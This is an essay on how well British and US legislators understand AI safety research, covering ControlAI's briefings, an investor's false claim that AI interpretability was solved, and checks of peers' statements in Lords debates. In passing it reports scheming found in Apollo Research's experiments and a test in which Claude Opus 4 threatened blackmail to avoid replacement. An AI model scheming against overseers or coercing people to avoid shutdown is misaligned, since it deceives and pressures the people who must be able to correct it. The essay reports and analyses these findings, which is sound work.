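The design works less well for AI company leaders because there are too few of them to divide into groups, and some will have seen newer internal results. There are more staff who advise leaders on releases, and a company could test those staff itself, using findings from its own evaluations.

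## Briefings, testimony and public statements as evidence

Nobody seems to have run a before-and-after test of this kind with legislators and AI findings. Outsiders learn how well legislators understand the research mostly from the people who brief them and from what legislators say in debates and hearings. In a briefing or a speech, a legislator is doing her ordinary work and can explain herself, which most questionnaires don't allow. But she also chooses what to talk about, so the mistakes outsiders can see depend on which subjects she raises.

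### What an adviser saw in British legislatures

The most detailed account is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), by a policy adviser at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez judged that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mostly used chatbots occasionally for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. She blames the parliamentarians' limited familiarity on lack of time, since an MP has three to five staff, many of whom mainly deal with constituents'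 problems.

The AI professionals in Field's survey rated their own familiarity, whereas García Martínez rated other people's without testing them. She also rated their familiarity with AI in general. A peer who uses ChatGPT only for speeches may know more about the wet-lab trial, from reading a newspaper, than a colleague who uses it all day.

García Martínez also lists the misconception that an AI system must be conscious or evil to scheme. Researchers use the word to mean that a model pursues its own aims while hiding this from the people in charge of it. A lawmaker who thinks scheming requires consciousness could hear about Apollo Research's 2024 experiments, in which several models schemed, remember the result correctly, and dismiss it because chatbots aren't conscious. A survey would class her as disagreeing with the result, but she disagrees only because she has misunderstood the word.

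García Martínez also quotes remarks that aren't about findings. One parliamentarian said that if a company's AI system posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. That is a belief about how companies work, which no evaluation score contradicts. A staff member said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" The staff member was probably judging AI from a few disappointing chats, which García Martínez says is fairly common. She doesn't count how many people held each of these views.

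Parliamentarians as a whole may know less than those she met, because the people she met had agreed to a 45-minute briefing and she at first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI. But her job is to inform lawmakers, so she has a reason to notice what they don't know. She may also have missed much of their disagreement, since by her account parliamentarians are usually too polite to call an argument stupid, though many were happy to ask her basic questions.

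By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. Her account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, does not repeat the 80–85% estimate, so it is unclear from the two accounts whether familiarity rose. She does report that MPs had begun using debates and newspaper articles to call for a ban on superintelligence, and that peers had questioned ministers about one. She attributes this partly to the visible spread of deepfakes and the pace of AI development, which would have made the subject more prominent even without the briefings.

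She also expected Conservative and Labour members to react differently, but found that party mattered less than whether a member had studied computer science, worked on related legislation, or had a child in the technology industry. If she is right, party loyalty may not yet affect how British politicians interpret AI results, although it affected how Danish councillors interpreted the school figures. But she mostly watched people hear one side's case, and politeness may have hidden some of the difference between the parties.

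### What a signature shows

García Martínez ends her briefings by asking lawmakers to support a campaign statement, and she treats public support as a sign that a lawmaker understands the issue. In the first of the statement's three short paragraphs, ControlAI reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. This is true, and a lawmaker can check it without reading any research. The second paragraph praises specialised AI and predicts that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. The third calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Whether a lawmaker signs the statement therefore doesn't show whether they know any evaluation results.

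ControlAI's campaign has gathered signatures quickly. lgonza and a co-author counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and compared the campaign with eight others in Britain, including Friends of the Earth's push for a climate law. They conclude that ControlAI, with about three full-time advisers, recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any of them. Both disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft. Their assessment is therefore only partly independent, and it measures recruitment rather than parliamentarians' knowledge of AI safety findings.

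The share of lawmakers who signed rose over time, which is a reason not to treat signatures as a measure of understanding. About one in three signed in the first 70 or so briefings, and by May 2026 the overall rate was 48.5%. If each meeting involved one lawmaker and none of the early group signed later, about 60% of those in the last 90 meetings signed. García Martínez explains that after 40 or 50 people had signed, supporters introduced their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join once they saw people they trusted on the list. That is a sensible way for a busy MP to decide, but it makes later signatures weaker evidence of what the signer had learned.

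ControlAI could find out what lawmakers know with little extra effort. Its advisers have already met more parliamentarians than the 100 MPs who answered the climate question. They could begin each briefing with one question about a named source's findings, such as what Apollo Research reported about scheming, and record the answer before explaining anything. That would give them a better record of what lawmakers know than any survey so far. They could ask again at a follow-up meeting.

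### Expertise in the US Congress

Accounts from Washington describe a similar lack of knowledge. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who reports that people in at least five congressional offices were very surprised to learn from the advocate in December 2024 that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Mass_Driver also reports that in February 2025 a member of the House of Representatives did not know that people can't simply read a large language model to see how it works. Mass_Driver was arguing for more advocates in Washington and so had a strong reason to choose striking examples.

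Reporting from 2026 focuses on how few experts Congress can consult. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says staff often come to him because their boss wants to "do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. These staff know they lack answers, so they are probably easier to help than staff who are misinformed. Hammond also says technical talent is particularly scarce on the right.

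Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technology. The office produced some 750 reports before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a team to do similar work. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Companies also offer briefings of their own, and Kosar worries that legislators have nobody to help them understand what they aren't being told.

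A lack of experts makes it harder for legislators to learn about findings, but it doesn't show which findings they have missed. A company's briefing may describe one evaluation accurately and leave out a less flattering one. The people quoted also have remedies to promote. Hammond's think tank trains congressional staff in AI policy, and Kosar co-wrote a 2018 paper on reviving the technology office.

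Policy staff may also know about results and decide not to use them. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy who had used AI benchmarks or decided against using them. Most took scores as a sign that one model was better than another. Those in product development and policy often found benchmarks inadequate for real decisions, partly because the tests didn't reflect how people would use the models. An aide who leaves a benchmark score out of a memo may therefore have known it and judged it irrelevant. Nineteen interviews across three fields are too few to show how common this is among policy staff.

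### Andreessen Horowitz and the black box

Mass_Driver's member of Congress didn't know that AI models are hard to interpret. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told two governments that researchers had solved that problem.

AI models are often called black boxes because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, not from code that developers write line by line. Anyone who has the model can look at every number and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out why.

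In a November 2023 letter to President Biden, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that advocates of safety guidelines often mention the "black box" problem, meaning that people can't see how AI models reach their conclusions, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes the passage. It is part of If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about the danger of superhuman AI. The letter's signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta. The firm later made the same claim in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models.

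Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, also made the claim to a US Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023. He wrote in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023) that recent advances had "now solved this problem". He named no study, though earlier in the statement he had complained that people who warn of an AI catastrophe offer little or no data.

Casado's argument for open-source AI depended on the claim that the black-box problem had been solved. He compared open-source software to peer review, in which thousands of people read each line of code and look for flaws. This can work for ordinary software because a programmer can read the code and see what it does. An openly released AI model consists mostly of numbers that nobody can read in this way, so outsiders can't inspect it as Casado described unless somebody has solved that problem.

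Nobody had solved the problem, though the firm may have had in mind an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2023. It sorted the activity of 512 artificial neurons into more than 4,000 patterns, many of them meaningful to people. This was a real advance, but on a tiny, single-layer model. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the firm's statement was false. In 2024 Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

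Interpretability has advanced since then. The research lab Transluce investigated why a small model answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, and found that parts of the model associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September were unusually active. When the researchers suppressed the parts for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly. *If Anyone Builds It* ranks this demonstration among the field's most impressive up to the end of 2024, though it explained only one mistake in a small model and the method took considerable ingenuity to develop.

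Other specialists also describe interpretability as an unfinished science. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, sets out what the field had yet to solve. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour from a model's internal mechanisms, because they don't understand those mechanisms. In June 2026 a blog post by another investor, SignalFire's *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?*, cited a *New York Times* article on researchers who were still struggling to map even small parts of models. This evidence is second-hand, but it agrees with the other sources. The first investor's claim was wrong in 2023 and would still have been wrong in June 2026.

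### Ignorance, careless signing or advocacy

The people who made the claim may have had different reasons for making it. Carmack, who runs a start-up that aims to build human-level AI, later said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". If his account is accurate, he did not hold a false belief about interpretability when he signed, because he hadn't noticed the sentence. His signature was evidence only that he broadly supported the letter.

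A government official who saw the names of Carmack and LeCun could reasonably have assumed that experts had checked the technical claims. ControlAI relies on a similar assumption when García Martínez shows parliamentarians the list of people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. That statement was a single sentence, so its signatories are far less likely to have missed something in it. But Carmack's admission is still a reason to be cautious about treating parliamentarians' signatures as proof that they understand AI.

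Casado's case is harder to judge. According to If Anyone Builds It, he also acknowledged when pressed that the claim wasn't true. He may have believed it in 2023 and learned later that it was false. An investor could have read an excited account of Anthropic's experiment and mistaken a first step for a solution. Nanda thinks the error is too large to be a reasonable misunderstanding, but he was describing what a machine-learning researcher should know, and Casado is an investor.

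Several facts suggest that Andreessen Horowitz was more interested in winning the argument than in checking it. The firm gave no source for a claim that its case for open-source AI needed. Long passages in its *written evidence on Large Language Models* match Casado's Senate statement almost word for word, with Britain in place of the United States. The firm did not edit the text thoroughly, and told the House of Lords that "America's AI leadership is crucial" just before a sentence about Britain's place as a technological beacon. A firm that reuses text with so little checking can easily repeat an error to another government.

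Casado also campaigned against an AI safety bill in California, a successful "crusade" described by Brice (2024) in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*. That December, in *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*, Casado (2024) asked governments to base their rules on evidence. *If Anyone Builds It* found no sign that the firm or any signatory had written to either government to correct the claim. The book advocates much stricter control of AI and may have missed a private correction.

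None of this proves that Casado knew the claim was false when he made it. People who want a conclusion often accept weak evidence for it, as the Danish councillors did. Most likely, somebody at the firm wrote down a convenient claim without checking it, and at least one signatory didn't read it closely.

Drafts of the letter would be the best evidence. If the author had cited Anthropic's experiment beside the sentence, the most likely explanation would be that the author mistakenly believed it. If a technical adviser had marked the sentence as false and the firm had kept it, the firm would have knowingly misled two governments. A draft with no comments would point to carelessness. An interviewer could also ask each signatory what the letter said about the black box before asking whether it was right. A signatory who couldn't answer the first question probably signed the letter without reading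 it.

The evidence is even less informative about the people who received it. The inquiry's report, the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), is a text that a committee agreed on after hearing many witnesses. Someone would have to ask the members to learn whether any of them believed the firm.

### Checking what peers said

Two short debates in the House of Lords in 2026 contain claims specific enough to check against their apparent sources. The first, on 8 January, was about keeping advanced AI safe and controllable. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Goldsmith said that in an experiment an Anthropic system had tried to blackmail its managing engineer when told it would be shut down.

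This is a fair account of a test that Anthropic reported in May 2025. Its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at an invented company and read emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Goldsmith made clear that this was an experiment, but not that Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. He also called it a glimpse of what losing control looks like. A sceptic could accept every fact in his account but dispute the result's relevance, on the grounds that an artificial scenario shows little about real use.

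Lord Fairfax, who opened the debate, overstated a risk when he said that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. The range seems to come from a 2023 interview in which Amodei gave it as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, including through people misusing AI. Such a catastrophe could leave most people alive, so Fairfax's version was narrower and more frightening than Amodei's forecast. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech, and the record doesn't show where the change was introduced.

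Baroness Foster made a smaller mistake than Andreessen Horowitz, in the opposite direction. She said that modern AI systems are grown, not built piece by piece, and that no one, including their developers, understands them. This is roughly right about whole models, but researchers do understand some parts, as the work on 9.11 shows. García Martínez recommends memorable lines for briefings, including "AI is grown, not built" and Amodei's remark, which Goldsmith quoted, that developers may understand 3% of how their systems work. She chooses lines that parliamentarians can repeat when asked why they support the campaign. A peer who repeats one has remembered the briefing but may not know what researchers have tried or found.

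In the second debate, on 4 June, peers discussed a possible AI bill, and Hansard (2026) records Lord Tarassenko saying that Anthropic predicts a greater than 50% probability of AI improving itself recursively by 2028. In May, The Decoder had reported a similar forecast from Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at about 60%. If that was Tarassenko's source, he got the number about right but attributed one founder's estimate to the whole company. The slip is weak evidence that he knows little about AI, since he is an Oxford professor of electrical engineering and may have shortened the attribution to fit a speech of about two minutes.

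Lord Markham may have overstated what testing can do. He said that the previous government had created the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, to make sure they work as intended. No current test can do this. Evaluators can find bad behaviour, but a model that passes may still misbehave in situations they didn't try, and Amodei explains in his essay why developers can't rule this out by looking inside the model. Still, Markham was describing the institute's purpose and didn't cite a result, so a strict grader wouldn't count his remark as either accurate or inaccurate.

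Peers also contradicted each other about an American policy announced that week. Baroness Alexander said that President Trump's executive order compelled developers to submit new frontier models for review. Lord Taylor implied that the American scheme was voluntary when he asked ministers to go further than the Americans by making such a scheme "mandatory, not voluntary". Neither statement concerns a research finding, but the contradiction shows that even people who follow the subject can quickly get a simple fact wrong.

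The clearest disagreement came from Lord Rees, an astronomer, who told the June debate that experts such as Geoffrey Hinton speak of human extinction and that this "may be an exaggeration". He was more worried about failures or sabotage of electricity grids, satellite navigation and the internet. He described the view he was rejecting, so a listener can tell that he had heard it. Most speakers in a short debate don't do this, so if a peer never mentions extinction, a listener can't tell whether they dismissed the idea or never thought about it.

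Questions at hearings also hint at what legislators know. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought most of a House hearing on AI and authoritarian countries was rehearsed rhetoric, but found some of the questions excellent. A good question shows that someone in the legislator's office understood the subject, though that may have been the aide who wrote it.

These examples can't show how often legislators get research wrong. The peers who spoke had chosen to attend a debate on AI, and claims picked because they are easy to check may contain more or fewer errors than other claims. To estimate a rate, a researcher could list every claim about a named AI study or forecast in a year of debates, draw a random sample, and have two specialists independently check each claim against its source. The specialists should record omissions separately from errors, since a speaker with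 two minutes has to leave things out. The researcher could then ask each speaker where the claim came from, because Hansard records this only if the speaker mentions it, as Fairfax did.
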